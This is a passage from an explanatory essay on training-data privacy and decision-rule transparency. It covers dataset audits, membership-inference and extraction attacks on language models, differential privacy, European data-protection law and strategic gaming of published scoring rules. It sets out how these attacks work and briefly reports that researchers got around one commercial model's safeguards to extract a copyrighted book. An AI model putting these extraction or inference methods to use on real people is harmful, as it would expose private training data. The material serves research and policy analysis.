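Every picture in CommonPool was already on the web, but collecting them could still expose the people in them. A passport on an obscure page has some protection because nobody would find it without knowing where to look. Legal scholars call this protection practical obscurity. Putting the page in a collection that anyone can search removes that protection, even though it reveals no secret in the ordinary sense. Prior publication is a fair defence for including a press photograph of a politician, or much of what people post to attract employers.

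LAION-5B, an earlier collection that overlaps heavily with CommonPool, had a public search tool for its pictures. Its creators said people could use it to find their own pictures and ask for their removal. But Hong and colleagues point out that a stalker or a fraudster could have used it equally well.

The reply also assumes that the person in the picture chose to publish it. In one case, a military document with a social security number seems to have come from an account in its owner's name on a social network, but CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original would not have removed it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 50 websites that supplied the most pictures to an English-language part of CommonPool, and found that 60% of those pictures came from sites whose terms forbid automated collection. A site's terms are not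 the wishes of the people in its pictures, but they do count against the idea that everything on the web is free to take. European data protection law covers personal data even when they are public. California and Oregon exempt some information that people have made public themselves, though Hong and colleagues argue that a program collecting billions of pictures cannot reasonably tell which information is exempt.

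People also change their minds about what they want online. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21% of the links no longer worked, often because the website refused access. The table still contained the captions, and anyone who had downloaded the collection earlier could still have the pictures. The dataset's creators can correct their own copy, but not other people's copies or the models developers have already trained on the data.

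### Asking for removal

The website that hosts CommonPool offers a tool that lets people search for their information and have it removed. Someone listed as a reference on another person's résumé has no reason to use it. Even if she did, the removal would affect only later downloads. To have her information deleted from existing copies, she would have to write to every developer who had one, without knowing who they were. When someone found a picture of their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's creators answered that the website hosting the picture was responsible.

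Secrecy would not help her with this, because a company that keeps its data private may hold the same résumé without her ever finding out. She can at least search a published collection. Hong and colleagues could do their audit only because CommonPool was public, and they acknowledge that such audits may encourage developers to disclose less. The ability to check is an advantage of publication, but a company could let people find out whether it holds their data without publishing the data.

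### Describing the data without releasing them

The training-data laws in California and Europe require developers to describe their data, which is much safer than releasing them. The bank could state that it used 10,000 loans made between 2015 and 2024, that the data included each borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and that 5% of the borrowers defaulted. No neighbour could match this description with a voter list, because it contains no individual records. A description can still expose people if it is too detailed. A table of default rates by postcode would reveal whether the only borrower in a postcode had defaulted, so the bank should combine small groups or leave them out.

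Readers of a dataset's description learn only what the developer knows and chooses to include. CommonPool's creators stated in their documentation that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They were right, but a developer could write that without inspecting the data, and readers could not have learned from it that the collection contained passports or that the blurring had missed 100 million pictures.

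Someone other than the developer therefore has to examine the records, but does not have to republish them. Hong and colleagues kept the pictures on a secure server, published counts, and altered the details of their examples so that nobody could find the originals. Readers learned far more about CommonPool from this work than from the dataset's documentation, without seeing personal documents such as passports.

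## How a published model reveals its training data

A bank could publish its model but keep its loan records private. This would prevent re-identification, which requires the records themselves. But training derives the model's weights from those records, so outsiders who study the weights or outputs can sometimes work out who was in the training data, or even recover parts of it. This matters most when developers publish weights but withhold data, as Meta and DeepSeek have done, because outsiders can read public data directly.

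### Telling members from non-members

Membership inference, working out whether a given record was in a model's training data, often relies on overfitting. The bank's model with a weight for every postcode got 4% of its training loans wrong and 18% of its test loans. Suppose a neighbour knows a borrower's finances and that she repaid a loan somewhere, and thinks there is a 50% chance that her record was in the bank's training data. If the model correctly predicts that she would repay, he learns little, because it is correct for 96% of members and 82% of everyone else. The chance that she is a member rises from 50% to 96/(96 + 82), or 54%.

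Some records are much more exposed than this average suggests. The same model gave a weight of −60 to a postcode whose only borrower had defaulted, and a neighbour who knows that she borrowed from the bank can tell from the weight that she defaulted. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* against judging membership inference by its average accuracy. They measure how many people in the training data an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few others, such as one in 1,000. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard.

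Membership in the training data can be sensitive even if the attacker learns nothing else. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person is in the training data also learns their diagnosis. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites a successful 2008 attack on genetic data that the US National Institutes of Health and other organisations had published only in aggregate.

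### Turning the difference into a likelihood ratio

Carlini, Chien and colleagues proposed a stronger attack that compares the outputs of models trained with and without a particular record. The attacker trains many reference models on similar loans, some with the borrower's record and some without it, and notes the log-odds each model assigns to her actual outcome. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains that log-odds suit this purpose because they roughly follow a bell curve.

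Suppose the models trained without her record give her log-odds of 1 on average, a 73% chance of repaying, and those trained with it give 2.8, or 94%. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the bank's own model gives her log-odds of x, the height of the second bell curve at x divided by the height of the first is

likelihood ratio = e^(1.8 × (x − 1.9))

At x = 1.9, halfway between the averages, the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing. At x = 2.8 it is about 5, so this output is about five times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to this attack. This statistical result shows that no other test of the same output catches more members at the same rate of false alarms. If the attacker flags only people with log-odds above 4.09,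 where the ratio is about 52, the test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members.

How far the attacker can trust a flag depends on what share of the people he tests are members. Suppose he tests 2,000 people, half of them members, and flags 100 members and one other person. A flag is then right about 99% of the time. If he runs the same test on a million people, of whom 1,000 are members, he still flags 100 members but also 999 others, so a flag is right only about 9% of the time. A stranger who tested a whole country for the bank's 10,000 borrowers might likewise be wrong about most of the people he flagged. A colleague who already knows that a borrower used one of two banks can trust a flag far more, because the chance that she is a member is already about half.

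### Why language models are harder targets

A language model's training data may contain trillions of tokens, and developers often train on each document only once, so one document changes the weights very little. Membership in the training data is also harder to define. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was not in the training data may overlap heavily with one that was, and that a paraphrase may preserve someone's private information without matching the original.

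Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack at an unprecedented scale. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. When models made a single pass through the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7 with 128 reference models for each attack, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Less data or more repetition could make the attack more effective. The AUC was 0.753 for a model with 140 million weights that saw only about a seventh of the recommended amount. When a model of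 that size went through the full amount ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Earlier studies reported figures of around 0.8 for attacks that needed much less computation, but many of them used older documents as members and newer ones as non-members, which an attack can separate by topic or style. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that on the same tests, methods with no access to the model have done far better than published attacks.

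Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by flipping a coin to decide which document in each of 7,814 pairs to include in training. They had matched the paired documents by source, length and difficulty. They then repeated the last stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which had not used the chosen documents.

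Including a document in the training data once raised its likelihood by more than its partner's in 85% of pairs. Yet a test that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data identified only 3.8% of those in it. If one candidate in 500 were in the training data, more than 99% of flags would be wrong. After eight exposures, the test identified 79% of training documents, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to detect when the attacker set a separate threshold for them.

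An author with many documents has a better chance of proving that a developer used them. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, given a good comparison model.

Publishing the training method helps the attacker build that comparison model. Without a comparison model, the best attack had an AUC of 0.566. Using an earlier published version of OLMo for comparison raised the AUC of a simple attack to 0.603, and using a second model trained by the same recipe on the same data in a different order raised it to 0.745. A developer that published its recipe and most of its data but withheld a sensitive part would therefore make that part easier to test for. An attacker who had to guess the data mixture would probably do worse.

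### Passages that a model can repeat

Membership inference requires the attacker to have a candidate record already, whereas extraction can yield text the attacker does not have, by getting the model to reproduce passages it has memorised. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, some containing names and telephone numbers. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce training text, even though OpenAI had trained it to answer in conversation.

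Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the next 50. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if the model gave each correct token a 90% chance, the chance of an exact continuation would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A 50% chance of an exact continuation is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the passage.

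In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection that Meta used to train LLaMA. At every tenth character of each book, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the text that followed. For two books, the table shows the share of the text that lay within passages each model would reproduce at least 1% or at least 50% of the time.

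| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% / 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% / 43.3% | 0.4% / 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% / 4.4% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.3% / 0.3% |

Books3 was in the training data of all three models, so inclusion alone does not explain the differences in how much they memorised. Larger models generally memorised more, and so did newer versions of Llama. Most models memorised little of most books, and Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3. But given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated almost the entire book. As a check, the researchers tested books published after Llama was trained and found no memorisation beyond copyright notices and popular quotations.

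These figures may still be too low, because Cooper and colleagues counted only exact continuations in this test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of text that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but at least an 86% chance of reproducing with a few small changes.

Popular books are a poor guide to the risk for private individuals, because their text appears all over the internet, while a borrower's record may appear only once. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were in it, but the researchers could not extract any of the texts in practice. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages is less safe, and an average extraction rate would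 not show her risk, just as Llama's 0.6% does not show how much of *Harry Potter* could be extracted.

### What access to the weights adds

Training text can be extracted from a model through queries alone. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, neither of which refused. They recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, after 4%. The settings varied between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

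Someone with the weights can calculate the exact probability of any passage without waiting for the model to produce it. They can also choose how the model selects its words, and they face no output filters, usage limits or account closures. Ahmed and colleagues could tell the four companies about the weakness and give them 90 days to respond, but a developer cannot repair weights it has already published, so an attack invented next year will work on them too.

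Weights can reveal a record that the developer withheld from the published data. Suppose the bank trains its logistic model on 8,000 loans, then publishes the exact weights and every loan except that of one borrower who objected. The model's error on each loan is its predicted probability of repayment, minus 1 if the borrower repaid or 0 if not. If the model fits its data as well as possible, these errors add up to zero over all 8,000 loans. They also add up to zero if each is first multiplied by the borrower's income, or by the borrower's debts.

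An outsider can add up the 7,999 published loans. Suppose the three totals are −0.1824, −5.473 and −3.649. The missing loan must then contribute 0.1824, 5.473 and 3.649 to bring them to zero. Dividing the second number by the first gives the borrower's income, €30,000, and dividing the third by the first gives her debts, €20,000. Her error is positive, so the model's probability was above her outcome, which means she defaulted. For a small model, therefore, the bank cannot protect a borrower merely by deleting her row. The calculation fails if the bank rounds the weights heavily or withholds many loans, and language-model training does not reach such an exact balance.

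### What explanations reveal

An explanation can reveal whether someone was in the training data even if the bank hides its probabilities. In the logistic model with a weight of 0.05 on income, an extra €1,000 of income raises the probability p of repayment by about 0.05 × p × (1 − p). That is 1.25 percentage points when p is 50%, but only 0.24 points when p is 95%. Anyone who sees this gradient can therefore tell how confident the prediction is, and an overfitted model's predictions tend to be more confident for people in its training data.

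Shokri, Strobel and Zick were the first to study this risk extensively. They tested explanations that use gradients and explanations that measure how small changes to the input affect the output. They found that gradients can reveal whether a record was in the training data, and that developers may therefore have to trade transparency against privacy. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), later researchers also found leaks from counterfactual explanations and from explanations of a model's overall behaviour. If the bank explained a refusal by showing the applicant the most similar past borrowers, it would give out training records directly.

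As with copying, the danger comes mainly from a public tool that explains any input, because a neighbour could enter a past borrower's details and use the explanation to infer whether the borrower was in the training data. A letter to a new applicant reveals little about who is in the training data, since she is not in it herself.

### Limiting the effect of one record

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model about a single record. It requires that training give nearly the same range of results with a record as without it. Training has to be random for this to be possible. For any set of possible models S, the condition is

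P(S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(S without the record) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. The number δ (delta), usually tiny, allows for rare results that break the limit set by ε.

The condition also limits every membership test. The share of members that a test catches can be at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. The earlier test caught 10% of members with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 100. That result would be impossible if ε were below about 4.6. The table ignores δ and gives the most that an attacker could achieve.

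| ε | Members caught at 0.1% false alarms | Confidence, starting from 1 in 2 | Confidence, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 8 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 75% |

These limits hold even against someone who knows all the other records, like the outsider who found the missing loan. Most attackers know much less and will do worse, so an ε of 8 may still prevent many practical attacks even though it guarantees very little.

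The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is to add noise to each step:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately. Here this means the direction and size of the change in the weights that the example calls for.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can have more than a certain effect.
4. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the batch size.
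5. Change the weights accordingly, add this step's privacy loss to a running account, and repeat.

The single defaulter in the bank's postcode could no longer easily push a weight to −60, since the limit would apply to her gradient and noise would hide much of what remained. The bank would also lose information about unusual borrowers, because the procedure cannot distinguish an informative exception from an accident.

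### The cost of a private language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's chips, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch.

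The batches were so large because the amount of noise does not depend on the number of examples, so it has far less effect when averaged over 518,000 sequences than over 500. But the noise applies to every weight, so it harms a larger model more. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than developers would otherwise use.

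VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Google's Gemma 3 of the same size scored 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. Google compares VaultGemma to models trained without privacy protections about five years earlier, though on HellaSwag it scored below GPT-2's 47.9%. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older design and training method of Gemma 2, rather than from privacy.

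The protection worked in Google's own test. The developers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and found no memorisation, even when they counted output that differed slightly from the original text. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy of a sequence separately. For seven copies the limits multiply, so ε rises from 2 to 14 and e^ε from about 7 to 1.2 million. A bank could avoid this problem by applying the guarantee to all of a borrower's records together.

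Google's later work has concentrated on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) present tools for fine-tuning privately. Private fine-tuning takes less computing than training a new model, but it leaves the original training data unprotected and can greatly reduce accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that, with an ε of 8, accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell from 90% to 77% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 91% to 84% for VaultGemma. On a harder test, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 80% to 48%. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more points on each test, so most of the loss came from using private fine-tuning at all.

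### When a model counts as personal data

European data protection law applies to a model if regulators regard it as containing personal data. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, when that is the case. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, concludes that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, because a model can contain personal data even though it consists only of numbers.

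A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or from its answers to queries, is insignificant. Regulators must consider every means of extraction that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide such data, for example by imitating a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

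The chance of extracting personal data has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average rate of extraction is not enough. Publishing a model makes this test harder to pass. The EDPB distinguishes a model that only employees can use from a public one, which unknown people may attack with unknown methods. It counts differential privacy in a developer's favour, but warns that passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. A developer that cannot document effective measures may be in breach of the law for that reason alone.

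If a model is not anonymous, a company that downloads and uses it must also make an appropriate check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully when training it. At the time of the opinion, the board was planning guidelines on anonymisation and on collecting data from the web for generative AI.

The bank's original model, with four weights derived from 8,000 loans, would probably count as anonymous if the bank published it without the loans. The version with a weight for every postcode probably would not, because one of its weights shows that an identifiable borrower defaulted.

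## How people change their behaviour when a decision rule is published

If the bank published the four weights of its original model, every future applicant could see how to raise her score, though no past borrower would be exposed. Some applicants would raise their scores by becoming safer borrowers, while others would do so without becoming any safer. How much accuracy the bank loses depends on how many people respond in each way, how much money or effort it takes them, and how the bank reacts.

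### A game between the bank and its applicants

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later researchers use. It starts from a finding that the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school. If schools admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

The model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and each decision subject then changes her features if a better decision is worth more to her than the change costs. In symbols, a person with features x picks the features y that maximise

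f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts her and −1 if it refuses her, and c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y. Acceptance instead of refusal is worth 2, so she moves only if the cost is below 2. The decision-maker wants decisions to match what people deserved on their original features.

Suppose the bank now scores applicants on a longer scale and approves anyone with 600 points. Before anybody games it, the score is a perfect guide: everyone with 600 or more would repay and everyone below would default. A loan is worth €500 to an applicant, and each point costs €10 to fake. An applicant will therefore buy up to 50 points, and everyone from 550 up gets a loan. (Hardt and colleagues assume that someone who would only break even stays put. Here she goes ahead, which keeps the numbers round.)

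If five applicants start at each score from 500 to 699, there are 1,000 in all, and half of them deserve a loan. With the bar at 600, the bank also lends to the 250 who start between 550 and 599. It can respond by raising the bar.

| Published bar | Undeserving applicants approved | Average cost to a deserving applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 250 | €0 |
| 625 | 125 | €32.50 |
| 650 | 0 | €127.50 |

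With a cutoff of 650, the bank makes no mistakes, because only people who started with at least 600 can afford to reach it. But a deserving applicant at 600 has to spend €500 to get a loan worth €500 to her. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost in the last column the social burden, and argues that decision-makers should weigh it against accuracy. A bank that counts only its own losses would choose 650 over 625.

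Raising the bar works this well only if everybody pays the same price per point and the bank knows that price. An applicant at 550 whose accountant can add points for €5 each could reach 650 for €500. A deserving applicant at 610 who has to pay €20 a point would need €800, so she would give up.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a decision-maker can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is the difference between what two positions cost, as with buying books. For costs in general, even finding a rule close to the best one is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using their own model of how spammers would react. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged the costs.

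### The price of transparency

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) proposes a measure of what a decision-maker loses by publishing its rule. This "price of transparency" is the cost of the decision-maker's errors when people know the rule and respond to it, divided by the cost when everyone is truthful. If a bank's errors cost €100,000 a year under a secret rule and €150,000 under a published one, the price of transparency is 1.5.

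One of their examples is a committee that reads recommendation letters from professors who want their own students to get the job. The committee knows how much professors tend to exaggerate and allows for it, but doesn't know exactly how much any one professor has exaggerated. If the exaggeration varies as much as the students' quality and is unrelated to it, their formula gives a price of about 1.5 for sorting candidates into two groups and about 3 for sorting them into four. Most of the difference arises because sorting into four groups is much more accurate when the letters are honest, so the same loss is larger by comparison. A high price can therefore result from high accuracy with honest letters rather than from a great deal of harm.

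The ratio leaves out whatever applicants spend on gaming. It also assumes that nobody games a secret rule. Hardt and colleagues had already disputed this, since rules leak and outsiders can learn a lot from past decisions. In Germany, volunteers in the OpenSCHUFA project collected people's credit data to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit score.

### When applicants have to guess

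*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that sets its acceptance threshold to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. The bank expects applicants who know the approximate threshold to behave roughly as if they knew the exact one.

Suppose the secret bar is 650, but applicants have talked to friends and believe it is 640. Those who start between 590 and 639 pay to reach 640, and the bank refuses them all. It also refuses those between 640 and 649, who do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank therefore turns away all 250 deserving applicants who started below 650, even though only 50 people started between the rumoured bar and the real one.

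A guess that is too high does less damage. If applicants believe the bar is 660, those between 600 and 609 think they can't reach it and give up, so the bank loses 50 deserving customers. Everyone who starts between 610 and 659 gets a loan but spends more than necessary.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when it is public. The price is 25 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second. They proved that everyone whose decision depends on secrecy would be approved under the public rule and refused under the secret one. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each of these people who deserved the loan and removes one for each who did not, so the price can also be negative.

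Keeping the rule secret cannot correct more mistakes than the public rule makes. Secrecy must therefore increase the error rate (a positive "price of opacity") if it changes the decisions for a share of people more than twice the public rule's error rate. If the public rule gets 10% of applicants wrong and secrecy changes the decision for 25%, at most 10 points of that change are corrections and at least 15 are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 5 points. If the share of changed decisions is less than twice the public rule's error rate, secrecy may raise or lower the error rate.

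The researchers simulated this with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. When each simulated applicant had only a few examples to learn from, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 points. With 4,096 examples each, the drop was still about 4 points. Applicants with few contacts did worst. One applicant would have got a loan on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been unsuccessful, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. No real borrower changed anything, and the researchers judged creditworthiness by Prosper's own risk scores rather than by who repaid.

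These results apply to a bank that has already raised its bar to allow for gaming. Secrecy would help a bank that had left its bar at 600. If applicants believed the bar was 610, the bank would wrongly approve 200 people, compared with 250 if it published the bar. If they believed it was 590, the bank would wrongly approve nobody. But secrecy also prevents the bank from knowing what applicants believe when it sets its bar.

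### When publication makes applicants better

The lending example assumes that people can only fake their points. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model people who can also improve. An employer wants to hire talented people and looks at two features. One is causal, meaning that working on it makes a person more productive, as education can. The other is only correlated with talent and takes almost no effort to imitate. If the employer keeps its rule secret, applicants know about the causal feature but not the correlated one.

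In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) describe a software company that screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. While the rule is secret, good programmers get the job partly because of what they happen to read. Once the company publishes the rule, every applicant subscribes, so good programmers need another way to stand out, such as taking a demanding course. Suppose the job is worth €10,000 to an applicant and the course costs a good programmer €6,000 in fees and effort.

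If the same course would cost a weak programmer €12,000, only good programmers take it, so the company can tell the two groups apart and the people it hires are better trained. If the course would cost a weak programmer €8,000, everybody takes it and the company cannot tell them apart. It gains from publishing only if the course raises productivity enough to make up for the weak programmers it hires. So a firm can gain from publishing when talented people can acquire the causal feature at a much lower cost than others, or when that feature raises productivity a lot.

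The firm may gain more from publishing when the secret feature predicts talent well. Talented applicants have little reason to take the course if their reading habits already get them hired. But in this example each of them pays €6,000 for the firm's gain, and Wang and colleagues found that applicants are worse off in most of the cases where the firm prefers to publish.

Wang and colleagues' model shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It seems to fit lending fairly well, because a bank that publishes how much weight it gives to debts gives applicants a reason to owe less, and those who stay out of debt are safer customers. The model would fit poorly if none of the features in a rule affected the outcome, because applicants would have nothing useful to change.

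### Four conditions for harmful gaming

Cofone and Strandburg think that governments and companies cite gaming far too readily as a reason for secrecy. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases the risk of harmful gaming:

- The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change to their advantage.
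- Changing them costs less than the better decision is worth.
- The change improves the proxy without making the person more deserving, or showing more accurately how deserving she already is.

The table applies the conditions to a rule that selects tax returns for audit and to a credit score.

| Condition | Tax-audit flag | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Loose proxy | Yes. Large deductions are only a hint of cheating | Yes. Many people with poor scores would repay |
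| Changeable features | Yes for figures that only the taxpayer supplies, no for wages that an employer reports | Partly. A borrower can move a debt but cannot make her first account older |
| Worth the cost | Often. A different figure costs nothing to write down | Sometimes. Moving a debt is cheap, but a good payment record takes years |
| No real improvement | Yes, if she still hides the same income | Usually no. Someone who pays on time is a safer borrower |

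The US tax service keeps its audit formula secret and does not tell taxpayers their own scores. Suppose it announced that it audits everyone whose deductions exceed 20% of income, and no one else. A woman who earns $50,000 and claims $12,000 in false deductions would cut them to $10,000, so the government would recover tax on $2,000. But an honest man with the same income and $5,000 of real deductions would learn that he could invent another $5,000 without being audited. The published rule would give this low-risk taxpayer a reason to start cheating. The case for secrecy is stronger here than in lending, because a tax office relies on the fear of an audit to stop honest people from cheating.

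Credit scores only partly meet the conditions, and the industry's conduct suggests that it knows this. According to Wang and colleagues, Fair Isaac Corporation, which produces the FICO score used by many American lenders, keeps its exact formula secret to make gaming harder. Yet it tells customers that payment history counts for 35% of the score, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and credit mix for 10% each. Sax and Wang (2025) report in *From threat to opportunity* that the company sells this information in personal reports, which cost $19.95 for data from one credit bureau and $59.85 for all three. Customers also get a simulator that estimates how 24 actions would affect their scores.

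Sax and Wang call this "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". They object that it favours people who can pay and gives the company a reason to keep the rule secret, since nobody would buy advice about a rule that anyone could read. Much of the advice is about paying bills, which is hardly gaming the system. But a company that sells customers ways to raise their scores cannot consistently argue that explaining the score to people would ruin it.

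Even where gaming is a real danger, an organisation can disclose a good deal without increasing it. A defendant cannot exploit the fact that a model predicts rearrest, or that its developers trained it on one city's records. He can also do little about his age or past convictions. In their 2019 article, Cofone and Strandburg add that Canadian banks have had open criteria for mortgage risk since 2008. They see no gaming of these criteria, because applicants cannot fake income, employment and liquid assets. That is probably too strong, since people do overstate their income when lenders don't check it, but a bank that gets the figures from employers and other banks faces little risk of being deceived.

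Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a model with many features is hard to game, because a person would have to change several of them together and would not know which. This is a good reason to think that publishing a list of features is fairly safe, but it is less convincing for full transparency, because anyone who can download the weights can have a computer try a million combinations and pick the easiest one that works. If every applicant suddenly started wearing a suit, a human official might also notice, while a fixed model would keep giving the same credit for it.

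### Improving, correcting and gaming

Two applicants may both raise their scores after reading a bank's published rule. One pays off a loan for good, which makes her more likely to repay the bank. The other moves a debt to her brother for a week, which raises her score without making her more likely to repay.

The third applicant lives in the postcode that received a weight of −60 because its only past borrower defaulted, so she gives her parents' address instead. This deceives the bank, but if she would have repaid the loan, it also corrects the bank's mistake. Cofone and Strandburg similarly describe job applicants who change their names to get past a model trained on prejudiced hiring decisions. They count such corrections as a benefit of disclosure.

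The bank cannot tell the second case from the third, because in both it sees a feature that changed just before an application. It could wait to see which changes predict repayment, but that takes years. A bank that wants to encourage corrections would do better to remove the faulty weight. Publication can help with that too, because the applicant or a journalist can point out the weight.

Van den Boom (2025), in *The Right to Game AI-Systems*, proposes a right to game AI systems. She argues that in areas such as insurance, health and welfare, people face opaque systems run by far more powerful organisations, and that gaming is a legitimate way to resist and contest decisions. She compares it to ethical hacking, in which people break into systems to expose their faults. The proposal is speculative rather than a draft law, and is meant to challenge the habit of treating gaming only as a threat.

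Her argument works well for the woman with the faulty postcode, particularly if the bank ignores her complaints. It is weaker as a case for a general right, because gaming an accurate rule harms other applicants as well as the bank. In the lending example, the bank responded to gaming by raising its approval threshold, and 250 deserving applicants then had to spend an average of €255 each. Gaming also rewards people with money, time and well-informed friends, who are not usually the people a system treats worst. A right to challenge a decision would protect the woman but not the man who invents his deductions.

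### Evidence of gaming, and fear of it

People game rules that nobody has published. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online forums to organise and to exploit the company's system for assigning work, while Uber kept closing the loopholes it found. According to Sax and Wang, Tinder users trade theories about how the dating app ranks them, and some adjust how often they approve of others' profiles in the hope of ranking higher. These cases show that secrecy does not prevent gaming, but not how much more gaming publication would cause.

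Measuring how people respond to a published rule requires comparing their behaviour before and after they learn it. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover made this comparison for the poverty score that Colombia used to allocate welfare. Around the time local officials received the formula, a suspiciously large number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off. In a field experiment in Kenya by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues, decision rules designed to withstand manipulation did better than ordinary ones. These studies are better evidence than simulations, but there are too few to estimate how much a typical credit score or audit rule would lose by being published. The Colombian study is also limited to disclosure to officials, who could alter the records of many households.

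Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, reports interviews from late 2016 with 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, who worked on machine learning for tax offices, police forces, prisons and other public bodies in five countries. The head of analytics at one tax agency was willing to say publicly which areas it was modelling, such as particular sectors, but worried the model would become less useful if its weights were public. A police contractor described a fear that a gang would send nine people through a passport application to look for loopholes, so that a tenth could get through reliably.

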